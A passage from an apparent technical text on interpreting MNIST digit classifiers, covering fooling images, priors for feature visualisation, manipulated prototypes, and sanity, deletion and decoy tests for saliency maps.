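*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) shows how far such images can be from digits. The experiment used a version of LeNet, a small network of filters, that misclassified 0.94% of MNIST test images. The images were found by artificial evolution instead of gradient ascent, so the search needed only the network's output. The program kept the best image so far for each of the ten digits. In each round it picked one of these images, changed it at random and ran the network on the result. If the new image had a higher probability for any digit than the image stored for that digit, it replaced the stored image.

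Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of describing an image. The first was a list of 784 grey values, all random at the start. In fewer than 50 generations, every run produced images for all ten digits to which the classifier assigned a probability of at least 99.99%. These images looked like television static. The second used a small evolving formula that turns a pixel's position into a grey value, which favours symmetry and repetition. People had already used such formulas to breed recognisable pictures by hand, so the researchers hoped for recognisable digits. Instead they got strokes and regular patterns, to which the classifier assigned a median probability of 99.99% after 200 generations.

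Their search maximised the softmax probability rather than the logit, so the images are not quite prototypes in the sense used here. Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent on the probability for photographs, and again reached a probability of 99.99% with mostly unrecognisable images. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* later applied gradient ascent to digit networks. Starting from noise, it produced unrecognisable images with a probability above 90% for both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

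An obvious remedy is to show the network such images and label them as something else. Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class to MNIST, filled it with 6,000 of the patterned fooling images and trained a new network. They then evolved images against the new network, added 1,000 of those to the eleventh class, and continued in this way until they had 15 networks. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) lists the median probability that evolution reached against each one, including these:

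| Network | Training images | Error on MNIST digits | Median probability of new fooling images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no eleventh class) | 60,000 | 0.94% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 66,000 | 0.87% | 97.42% |
| 4 | 68,000 | 0.83% | 72.52% |
| 7 | 71,000 | 0.98% | 76.13% |
| 15 | 79,000 | 0.95% | 99.15% |

The median fell twice but recovered. The last network was about as easy to fool as the first, even though fooling images made up about a quarter of its training set. For a network trained on photographs, one round of retraining cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that fooling images are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits.

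Fooling images for the same digit still tended to share features across runs, such as vertical bars for a 1 and a horizontal bar in the lower half for a 2. The supplement also reports a test with two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network gave between 43% and 49% of the other's fooling images the label they had been evolved to produce, compared with about 10% expected from guessing. Both networks assigned at least 99% confidence to the same digit for 27% of the images. This suggests that networks trained on these digits respond to some of the same features, although each network also responds to features of its own.

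Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier learns the probability of a digit given an image, p(c|x), and not how probable the image is, p(x). The classifier divides the space of images into ten regions, and each may be far larger than the part of it that contains real digits. Deep inside the region for 3, the probability of a 3 can be close to 1 even with no real 3 nearby. This suggests including p(x) in what the search maximises.

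### Priors, from blurring to generators

A prior is any addition to the search that keeps the prototype near realistic images. Qin and colleagues list several simple ones. The squared penalty stops a few extreme pixels from dominating, and a slight blur after each step removes fine detail. One can also set pixels to zero if they are very faint or barely affect the score. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several of these for networks that classify photographs because earlier prototypes had been less recognisable. Priors also lower the score. In the supplement's trials on photographs, a 1% fade per step lowered the average probability to 98.6%. With stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99%, but some of the pictures were clearer.

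Zhu and Cangelosi shift, scale and rotate the image slightly at random in each round. Speckle that activates the node only in one exact position is then reinforced little, while a stroke still activates it after a shift of one pixel. For digits the rotations should be small, since a half turn makes a 6 into a 9. They also describe the image as a sum of waves and adjust the waves instead of the pixels, which they credit with suppressing noise. That change alone can't do much in plain gradient ascent, because a Fourier transform preserves directions and relative lengths, so the steps are the same apart from a constant factor. The smoothing must come from the random shifts, the starting image or larger steps for the low-frequency waves.

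A more ambitious approach is to learn the prior from data. Montavon and colleagues replace the penalty with a model of how probable an image is:

log p(c|x) + log p(x)

By Bayes' rule, this sum equals log p(x|c) plus a constant. If both models were exactly right, the prototype would be the most probable image of the digit c.

Another option is a generator g, a second network that turns a short list of numbers z, the code, into an image. The search then changes the code and not the pixels, and maximises

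log p(c|g(z)) − λ‖z‖²

The gradient runs back through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code, so the search only visits images the generator can produce. The penalty keeps the code near values that are common when generating images. Montavon and colleagues caution that a probable code doesn't always give a probable image.

They compared three priors on an MNIST classifier with three layers:

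| Prior | What it contains | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the mean image of the digit | The average of that digit | Classified with full certainty, but neither sharp nor realistic |
| Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine | How probable an image is, whatever the digit | Classified with full certainty, sharp and realistic |
| Generator, with a penalty on the distance from the digit's mean code | How to draw digits, and the average code of that digit | Classified with full certainty, sharp and realistic |

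The network's certainty did not indicate which prototypes looked like digits. Their realism was judged by eye from one picture for each digit and prior, not measured.

The middle column matters for reading such pictures. If m is the mean image of the 3s, the linear node's prototype under the first prior is

x = m + w / (2λ)

As λ grows, the weights have less effect on the prototype, which approaches m. Any outline of a 3 may then come entirely from m, the average of the training images, and a network that had learned nothing would produce the same picture. The generator's penalty adds information about the class in a similar way, so only the Boltzmann machine had no information about which digit to draw.

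### How much of the digit comes from the prior

Even a prior without information about the class can dominate the result. A log-probability can't rise above 0, so the classifier's term can barely increase once the network is confident. If the network gives a normal-looking 3 a probability of 0.98 and a strange image 0.9999, their log-probabilities differ by only 0.02. The normal 3 then has the higher total even if its log p(x) under the prior is only 1 higher, and over 784 pixels the difference may well be in the hundreds. The search therefore returns roughly the most probable image under the prior that the network confidently classifies as a 3. The logit doesn't level off, but using it means choosing how much weight to give each term.

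With a weak prior, activation maximisation shows what the network responds to, but the images may look so unlike digits that they explain little about how it classifies digits. A strong prior produces a convincing 3 but can hide the network's faults. For example, Carter and colleagues inferred that a few slanted strokes would make the Keras network classify other handwritten characters as 4s. A generator trained only on digits would rarely, if ever, draw such a character, so its prototype of a 4 would be a tidy 4 that doesn't reveal this fault.

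How strong the prior should be depends on the purpose. For finding faults in a network, Montavon and colleagues advise above all against a prior that fits the data too closely, and they consider a slightly weak one sufficient. For learning about a class that the network already classifies correctly, they advise against a weak prior, because it lets the prototype drift away from the data. Running the search again without the classifier's term is a useful control that takes little computation. Whatever appears in both pictures came from the prior or the start image.

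### Digits with more than one form

Some people draw a bar through the stem of a 7, and some leave the top of a 4 open. A single prototype can show only one form of a digit or a mixture of forms. The two-stroke node gives a mixture because the squared penalty is lower for two half strokes than for one full stroke. A prior centred on the class mean also mixes forms. If one writer in five draws the bar, the mean 7 has a bar at a fifth of full strength, and the prior adds this faint bar to the prototype regardless of how the network responds to bars.

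The simplest way to find more than one form is to search from several starting points. One search could begin with the average of the barred 7s and another with the average of the plain ones. Zhu and Cangelosi describe multifaceted feature visualisation, which produces separate pictures for the different kinds of image that activate a unit, such as different views of the same object. Montavon and colleagues also see a benefit in several local prototypes where a class has several peaks, but add that an exhaustive description isn't always necessary.

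The number of distinct results is hard to interpret. If nine starts produce the same image, as they mostly did for Erhan and colleagues, they may all have followed the easiest route to the same peak. If the images differ, the network may respond to several forms of the digit, or several patterns of noise may work equally well. A bar missing from every prototype of a 7 wouldn't prove that the network ignores bars, because a barred 7 may get a slightly lower logit and still be easy to classify.

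### A classifier with a model of each digit

The prior could instead be part of the classifier. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* builds a classifier from ten generative models, one for each digit. Each is a variational autoencoder, which learns to draw its digit from a short code. To classify an image, the program looks for the code with which each model can best redraw it. It tries 8,000 random codes per model and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. Leaving out constants, the score for digit c is

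s_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − ‖z‖² / 2 ]

where G_c(z) is the drawing and σ sets how much mismatch the model tolerates. The first term measures how badly the drawing fits, and the second how unusual the code is. This classifier gets 99.0% of the test images right, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network of filters.

The prototype of such a score can be found without a search. Both terms are at most zero, and both reach zero when the code is all zeros and the image is exactly what the model generates from that code. The prototype is therefore G_c(0), the model's most typical image of the digit. Because the prior is part of what this classifier computes, a prototype that looks like a digit reflects the classifier itself rather than a prior added afterwards.

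The classifier also handles off-distribution inputs differently. An ordinary softmax compares the ten scores only with one another, so it can give one digit a high probability even when all the scores are very low. Suppose the exponentiated score is 0.001 for one digit and 0.00001 for each of the others. The softmax gives the first digit a probability of 0.92. This model adds a constant, tuned on real digits, to all ten exponentiated scores before dividing. With a constant of 1, the first digit's probability would be 0.1001, barely above chance.

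In the test that produced unrecognisable images from the other two networks, the new model gave no confident answers far from the digits. Adding the same kind of constant to ordinary networks brought no improvement, so the generative models must contribute something essential. But the model's structure prevents the direct calculation of gradients, which the paper concedes may give it an unfair advantage against attacks. Failing to find such images is weaker evidence when the search has no exact gradient to follow. The design also didn't carry over easily to harder images, reaching only 54% accuracy in a preliminary trial on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

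### Prototypes that mislead

An ordinary network leaves its response to off-distribution inputs largely to chance, but somebody could also choose that response deliberately. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, did this to Inception-V1, a photograph classifier. Let F be an output node that responds to feathers and D one that responds to doughnuts. They trained an additional unit E to return 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the images that arise during a prototype search. A new node A then combines them:

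A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), with k very large

For a photograph, E = 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During a search, E = 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The node therefore classifies feathers but has a doughnut as its prototype. Geirhos and colleagues gave every output node the prototype of another class, and in another version made the prototypes show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E correctly distinguished photographs from search images in 99.5% of cases.

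Their second method works without such a detector by adding units that stay inactive on all the training images and become active only at the unusually high activity levels that a prototype search produces. Adding them to another photograph network gave all 512 units in one layer nearly the same prototype and didn't change the network's accuracy.

A digit classifier would be easy to manipulate in a similar way. One could add 20 × ReLU(c − 0.5) to the logit for 4, where c is the value of a corner pixel that is black in practically every MNIST image. The network would classify digits exactly as before. A search that starts from random noise would brighten the corner pixel whenever its starting value is above 0.5, but a search that starts from a black image would never find the added term. Trying several starting images would expose this crude trick, though perhaps not a trained detector like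 E.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such sabotage may rarely be plausible, and offer it mainly as proof that a prototype can be unrelated to what a node does with ordinary images. To test for a similar mismatch in an unmodified Inception-V1, they compared how prototypes and photographs activated its hidden units. If the prototype for a class shows what the network responds to in photographs, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of that class. They scaled similarity so that 1 was the level between photographs of the same class and 0 the level between photographs of different classes. The prototypes' similarity to photographs of their class was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

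They conclude that prototypes don't explain how networks process natural images. That seems stronger than the measurement allows, since it covers one network and one method of making prototypes. A picture with exaggerated features and no normal background would also change the activity of many units even if it showed the right features. Passing the test would prove little too, as they point out. A strong prior would help a prototype pass for the wrong reason, since a generator's realistic 3 activates the same units as other 3s simply because it is a 3. More modestly, they recommend using prototypes to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and always together with other evidence such as real images that activate the node, though those images can be manipulated too.

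Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that applies even if the search works perfectly and returns the images with the lowest and highest output, along with both outputs. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting the output for a new image from these two extremes can guarantee an error smaller than half the output range. The three small nodes from the section on occlusion illustrate this. All of them return 0 on blank paper and 1 with both strokes, which are their lowest and highest values, but with one stroke their outputs are 1, 0.5 and 0. The safest prediction for one stroke is therefore 0.5, which can be wrong by 0.5. The limit concerns the worst case, so typical prototypes may still be informative.

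Their result also covers linear nodes with more than one input, although the prototype w/(2λ) shows the weights exactly, because the prototype depends on a penalty. Without one, and with pixels between 0 and 1, the nodes 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.9b both have (1, 1) as their best image. With λ = 1, their prototypes are (0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45). Varying the penalty can also distinguish nodes that aren't linear. The two-stroke node and (a + b)/2 share a prototype at λ = 0.5, but at λ = 0.2 the two-stroke node still has (0.5, 0.5), while (a + b)/2 has (1, 1). A series of prototypes at different penalty strengths is therefore more informative than any one of them, although it isn't guaranteed to be enough for a network with hidden units.

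## Testing a heatmap by randomising the network and by deleting pixels

A program could draw a heatmap that highlights the strokes of a 4 just by tracing the ink, without using the network. The map would still look right to people, because they recognise a 4 by its strokes too. Nobody knows in advance which pixels an ordinary digit network uses, so there is no correct map to compare with. One common indirect test is to change the network and check whether the map changes with it. Another is to delete the pixels that the map marks and check whether the score falls.

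*Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2025) shows why such tests are needed. Kumar trained small networks to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart and drew saliency maps for one with 24 hidden units that separates 4s from 9s. For a correctly classified 4, the map was bright on the upright and the crossbar, and for a 9 it was bright on the loop and the stem. Kumar concludes that the network relies on the parts of the digit that a person would use. For a 4 that the network read as a 9, the map was dim on the crossbar and brighter on the upper part of the upright and the empty space beside it. Kumar calls this a "smoking gun" for the mistake.

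The conclusion may be correct. The bright empty space suggests that Kumar did not multiply the gradient by the image, which would have copied the strokes into the map. But the study doesn't describe a map from an untrained network or from one trained on wrong labels, so a reader can't tell how much of the pattern would have appeared anyway.

Kumar compares the heatmap only with one from a pruned copy of the network, made by removing the 95% of weights closest to zero. The two maps looked much the same, which Kumar takes as evidence that both networks reach their answers in the same way. Since the copy classifies almost as well as the original, a good method should give similar maps for both, but so would a method that ignores the network. A network that can't tell a 4 from a 9 would have provided a better test. Kumar could also have erased the crossbar of the correctly classified 4 to see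 whether the answer changed. Kumar does hide random patches of 7 by 7 pixels, but only to compare the accuracy of networks of different sizes.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two controls of the kind Kumar's study lacks. For the first, they replaced the weights of a trained network's output layer with random numbers and recomputed the heatmap for the same image. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until the whole network was random. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. If a method depends on what the network has learned, its map should change substantially.

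The networks tested included two MNIST classifiers. One had two layers of filters and another 1,024 hidden units, and classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. The other had only layers of 2,500 and 1,500 hidden units, without filters, and reached 98.7%.

To compare two maps, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by score and correlates the ranks. It is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They calculated it with both signed and absolute scores, which can give very different results. Suppose three pixels score 3, −2 and 1 in one map and −3, 2 and −1 in the other. The absolute values match, so their correlation is 1, but the signed correlation is −1 because pixels that count for the digit in one map count against it in the other.

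Randomising the weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that produces much cleaner pictures, hardly changed in any of the networks. In one example, its maps of a skeletal X-ray from a trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the heatmaps for a photograph of a bird still showed its outline, and the correlation between the absolute values of the original and new heatmaps stayed high. The signed correlation, however, fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

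### Training on shuffled labels

The second control keeps the training procedure but shuffles the labels of the training images, so that one 4 might be labelled 7 and the next 0. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks until the networks reproduced more than 95% of these shuffled labels. Since the labels were unrelated to the digits, the networks could only memorise them, and their accuracy on test images was no better than guessing. Adebayo and colleagues then compared the maps of these networks with those of properly trained ones on the same test images.

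For a 0 from the MNIST test set, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation map changed visibly this time, but it still had positive scores on most of the digit. Many signs changed in the gradient times input and integrated gradients maps, but the 0 was still easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network had learned nothing about what a 0 looks like.

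The effect was especially strong on MNIST because both methods multiply by the pixel value, which leaves only the inked pixels visible, whatever the network. A short calculation shows how far this can inflate the correlation. Suppose that 150 of the 784 pixels carry ink, a share of p = 0.19, and that two networks have completely unrelated gradients there. The absolute scores of all the inked pixels then rank above the 634 zeros in both maps. Within the ink, the order is random. For a large image, the rank correlation of the absolute values is

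3(1 − p) / (3(1 − p) + p²)

which is about 0.985. The signed correlation is about 0, because in each map half of the inked pixels are likely to rank above the zeros and half below. An absolute-value correlation close to 1 is therefore what one should expect on MNIST even if the two networks have nothing in common. Occlusion with a black fill has the same weakness.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this explanation by leaving out the multiplication. For MNIST networks trained on shuffled labels, ordinary integrated gradients still showed the digit, while the average gradient alone looked random. When they randomised the weights of a photograph classifier, the structural similarity of the maps was almost half as high without the multiplication as with it. In a text classifier, where the input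 has no outline to copy, integrated gradients changed whether or not the multiplication was included.

They recommend looking at both versions of a map, which takes no extra computation. The average gradient can't simply replace integrated gradients, though, because its values don't add up to the change in the score.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) still multiplies the gradient by the input, but does so for all ten digits and keeps a pixel's score for a given digit only if it is the highest of the ten and positive, or the lowest and negative. For a network trained on randomised data, the ordinary gradient-times-input heatmap still showed a 3, but the modified one did not. If the ten scores at a pixel were independent random numbers, only about one inked pixel in five would keep its score, which is enough to break up the outline. The method resembles the comparison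 between logits recommended earlier, because ink that raises all ten logits equally no longer counts.

Edges can appear in a plain gradient map too. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network with a single random 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. A pixel's gradient depends on which of the nine windows containing it activate the filter. Inside a uniform area, all nine windows respond alike, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. Near an edge, some windows are active and others are not, so the gradient changes and the edge appears in the map. The network's architecture therefore tends to produce outlines even without training.

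### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation blocks the signal at inactive ReLUs, as an ordinary backward pass does, but also wherever the signal itself is negative:

signal below the ReLU = signal above it, if the unit was active and the signal is positive, and otherwise 0

Dropping the negative signals removes much of the speckle, because positive and negative contributions no longer mix. But the result isn't the gradient of any score. The two-stroke node f(a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) and its twin g(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) show what goes wrong. Each cell gives the values for the two strokes:

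| Strokes (a, b) | Gradient of f and of g | Guided backpropagation, f | Guided backpropagation, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In f, the signal that reaches the hidden unit is −1, so guided backpropagation blocks it. The map is blank even for faint strokes, where more ink would raise the output. In g, the first hidden unit receives +1 and the second receives −1, and guided backpropagation lets only the +1 through. The two signals should cancel when both strokes are fully drawn, so the map wrongly marks strokes whose ink no longer affects the output. The two nodes compute the same function but get different maps, so guided backpropagation violates implementation invariance.

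The map for node g marks ink whenever ink is present, which may also help explain why guided backpropagation's maps change little when the network's weights are randomised. Adebayo and colleagues cite Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, which found that, under certain conditions, guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, even in a network with random weights.

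### The dispute over randomisation tests

One objection is that MNIST is poorly suited to this test, because the digit is the only object in the image. If an untrained network responds to ink at all, its map will show the digit, and so will a correct map of a trained network. The similarity therefore doesn't prove that the method is at fault. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) call this confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the maps explain, so its effect can look like a property of the method.

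They therefore designed tasks for which the maps of trained and untrained networks should differ. In one task, half of the MNIST images are missing half of the digit, and the network has to classify each image as complete or incomplete. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained network and for one with random weights.

In another experiment, each image contained a digit and sometimes also a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to identify the digit and a second learned to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each highlighted the object the network had to identify, and neither method's map resembled the one it produced for a random network.

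These examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. They are less help to someone with an ordinary MNIST classifier, because the guided map of a digit still looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Since both methods pass the revised test, Yona and Greenfeld conclude that it gives no reason to prefer either one and may be too weak to separate methods at all.

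A second group of critics objects to how the test measures change. A method that returned new random noise each time would get a perfect score, because any two of its maps would have a correlation of zero. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for a standard measure of structural similarity. Since the gradients of deep networks behave partly like noise, the test favours gradient methods for a reason unrelated to whether they explain the network.

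They also argue that a faithful map should retain some of its structure when only the top layers are random, because the lower layers still respond more strongly to some parts of the image than to others. Suppose two hidden units feed into a unit with random weights drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and one is ten times as active as the other. If the more active unit's contribution is positive, the less active unit's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time. In a digit network, the filters over the strokes will usually be more active than those over blank paper, so the strokes still influence the output when the output layer is random. This argument doesn't apply once every layer is random.

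Binder and colleagues investigated because two kinds of test conflicted. In three photograph classifiers, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back layer by layer much like deep Taylor decomposition, did badly under randomisation. But when they replaced the most important regions with blurred copies, the maps from these methods predicted the drop in probability much better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Several of them had developed LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, although their argument about noise doesn't depend on LRP. They accept the original idea but want to use randomisation only to check whether it affects the map, not to rank methods.

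Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test instead. One version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomises the network from the bottom layer upwards. In photograph classifiers, the gradient methods did worse on this version than on the original test, as one would expect if noise in the maps had improved their earlier results.

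The other version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's values into bins and calculates the entropy

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of pixels in bin i. A map with 90% of its values in one bin and 10% in another has an entropy of 0.33, and one with its values spread evenly over four bins has 1.39. The test's result is the relative increase in entropy after one randomises the whole network, here (1.39 − 0.33) / 0.33, or about 3.2. Histograms ignore position, however. If randomisation moved all the bright pixels to different places without changing their values, the result would be zero.

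Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of data and network, including a small network of filters trained on MNIST. The rankings changed considerably between the original test and the entropy version, which ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method ranked best in every setting, and in some settings a map of random numbers ranked above a real method. They also scored the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST, the original test scored between 0.54 and 0.60 and the entropy version between 0.62 and 0.74, depending on the methods compared. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree under randomisation, so all ten would pass if the test were scored only as pass or fail.

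The rankings of methods have therefore not held up, but the control is still useful for checking a particular claim about a particular map. If a map of a 4 looks the same for an untrained network, it can't be evidence that the trained network learned to use the crossbar, even if it did learn this. If the map changes, that rules out only this one explanation for its appearance. For a digit network, it makes sense to compare signed maps, randomise every layer and repeat the comparison with several random networks. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still reports the test for its own heatmaps, but as a complementary diagnostic.

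### Deleting the most important pixels first

Randomisation keeps the image and spoils the network. A deletion test keeps the network and spoils the image:

1. Divide the image into pixels or patches and rank them by the heatmap, highest first.
2. Delete the first one and record the score.
3. Delete the next one as well, and continue to the end of the ranking.
4. Plot the score against the number of deletions and calculate the area under the curve.

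If the map ranks the patches well, the score falls early and the area is small. Suppose that two maps rank the same four patches differently:

| Patches deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ranking | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Second ranking | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 6.0 |

The area is the average height of the curve when straight lines connect the points. For the first ranking it is (10/2 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 0/2) / 4 = 3.0. Both curves end at the same score because every patch has been deleted by then. The first ranking is better because it puts first the patch whose deletion lowered the score by 6 points.

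The test, known as pixel-flipping, goes back to *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced LRP. Samek, Binder and colleagues extended it from single pixels to regions in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned* (2015). Montavon and colleagues used it on MNIST, setting patches of 4 by 4 pixels to black.

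Replacing deleted patches with black makes the test too easy on MNIST for a map that only traces the ink. The background is already black, so deleting an empty patch changes nothing, and a ranking is penalised for putting empty patches before inked ones. Suppose that 15 of the 49 patches contain ink, that a blank image scores 0 and that the score never rises above its starting value. Any ranking that puts the inked patches first then reaches 0 within 15 deletions, so its area is at most about 30% of the starting score. If each inked patch contributes equally, a random ranking has an expected area of 50%. A copy of the image therefore beats a random ranking easily, without using the network. Comparisons on MNIST should include the ink itself as a ranking, and a heatmap needs to beat it to show that it depends on the network.

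### Turning an 8 into a 3

A test that Shrikumar and colleagues designed for DeepLIFT is much harder to pass by tracing strokes. An 8 becomes a 3 if one erases the left side of its loops. To find the pixels to erase, they computed two maps of the same image, one for each digit, and subtracted one from the other:

score for erasing pixel i = (importance of i for the 8) − (importance of i for the 3)

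They then erased the pixels with the highest positive differences, up to 157 of them (20% of the image), and measured how much the difference between the two logits changed. If a pixel on the left side scores 2 for the 8 and −1 for the 3, its difference is 3, so it is erased early. A pixel on the shared right side that scores 2 for both digits has a difference of 0, so it is not erased.

A map that only copies the ink is the same for both digits, so the differences are all zero and the test erases no pixels. Guided backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it discards the negative signals that distinguish one digit from another. The best results came from a version of DeepLIFT that treats positive and negative contributions separately. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, so Shrikumar and colleagues infer that the kind of saturation seen in the two-stroke node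 is not common on MNIST.

The test can only remove ink, so it works for turning an 8 into a 3 but not a 3 into an 8. It also compares only the two chosen digits. If the erased image looks like neither, the 3's logit can overtake the 8's while a third digit has the highest score.

### Unfamiliar images, retraining and infilling

In deletion tests, as in occlusion, the score may fall because the network has lost evidence or because the altered image is unlike the images it was trained on. A map might therefore do well by highlighting the pixels whose removal most disrupts the network's output, even if those aren't the pixels the network uses to classify the intact digit.

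Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR deletes the highest-ranked share of pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network on the damaged training images so that such images are familiar to it. If the heatmaps marked the important pixels, this network should be much less accurate than one trained after random deletions. Several common methods did hardly better than a random ranking. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applied the test to its own heatmaps, and accuracy fell steeply as more pixels were deleted.

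However, retraining produces a different network, which can learn to use other evidence. Suppose the original network recognises a digit by one stroke and ignores a second stroke that always accompanies it. A faithful map marks only the first stroke. After that stroke is deleted, the retrained network learns to use the second one, so accuracy doesn't fall and the map appears useless. ROAR therefore measures whether the marked pixels carry information that the rest of the image lacks, which isn't quite the same as whether the original network used them.

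The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the digit. Suppose a map marks all the ink and nothing else. Filling the marked pixels with black makes every image entirely black, so the new network can only guess and the map gets the best possible result. Filling them with mid-grey leaves a grey digit on a black background, which a new network can read easily, so the same map gets one of the worst results. Neither result is evidence about the original network, because the map was made without it.

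ROAD (remove and debias), introduced in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), is meant to close this leak without retraining the network. It fills each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the shape of the deleted region harder to detect and keeps the images closer to those the network was trained on.

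On thin pen strokes, though, such a fill can restore the ink that the test is supposed to remove. If a map marks a single pixel in the middle of a thick stroke, the fill puts the ink back because all the neighbouring pixels carry ink. If a map marks the whole stroke, the stroke disappears because most of the fill comes from the black surroundings. A speckled gradient map may therefore score worse than a smooth one even if both highlight the same stroke. Occlusion has the same problem, and better infilling doesn't remove it.

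### How much the verdict depends on the test

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how far the choice of fill changes the result. Their classifier sorts breast MRI scans into three classes. It is a transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and lets them exchange information. This allows a form of deletion that needs no fill, called attention masking, which simply excludes a patch from the exchange. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random ranking and three of the methods they tested. Lower is better:

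| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in the image | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

All the methods were about as good as a random ranking when deleted patches were filled with black, and HiResCAM was nominally worse. The same maps were clearly better than random with attention masking. The black fill apparently disturbed the classifier so much that it hardly mattered which patches were deleted first. The order of the two best methods also depended on the fill and on how much of the curve was included. They tied over the whole curve under attention masking, but Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly better over the first 30% of deletions.

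The black in this experiment was far darker than anything in the scans. In MNIST, 0 is the most common pixel value, so a black patch should disturb a digit network less. However, a convolutional digit network can't use attention masking as an alternative. One can at least repeat the test with several fills and check whether the heatmap beats both a random ranking and a ranking by ink with each fill.

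Poolpol and colleagues also found that part of a method's advantage can come from making its map for a specific class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random ranking. It is therefore unfair to compare a method that makes a separate map for each class with one that makes the same map for all of them, because the first has an advantage. They tested only one classifier, with an accuracy of 57% on 116 scans, so their ranking of the methods may not hold for other networks. The dependence on the fill is the more important finding, since it appeared with the maps, scans and network held fixed.

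## Testing the methods on classifiers whose cue is known

A more direct test than deleting pixels is to alter the digits before training so that a known cue gives away the label, then check whether an explanation finds that cue. Yona and Greenfeld ran such a test by adding shapes to digits. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers should say beforehand what result would count against a method, because a striking picture can make people feel that they understand a network even when the picture is not faithful to it. For example, if the network relies on a cue in the corner and the map marks only the digit, the method has failed.

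### Decoy MNIST

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of every MNIST image. In the training images, the shade of the square depends on the digit y:

shade = 255 − 25y

In the Decoy MNIST training images, every 3 has a square of shade 180 and every 7 has one of shade 80. In the test images, the shade is random. A small network with two hidden layers reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing on ordinary MNIST. On Decoy MNIST, the same design reached 99.6% in training but only 55% in testing.

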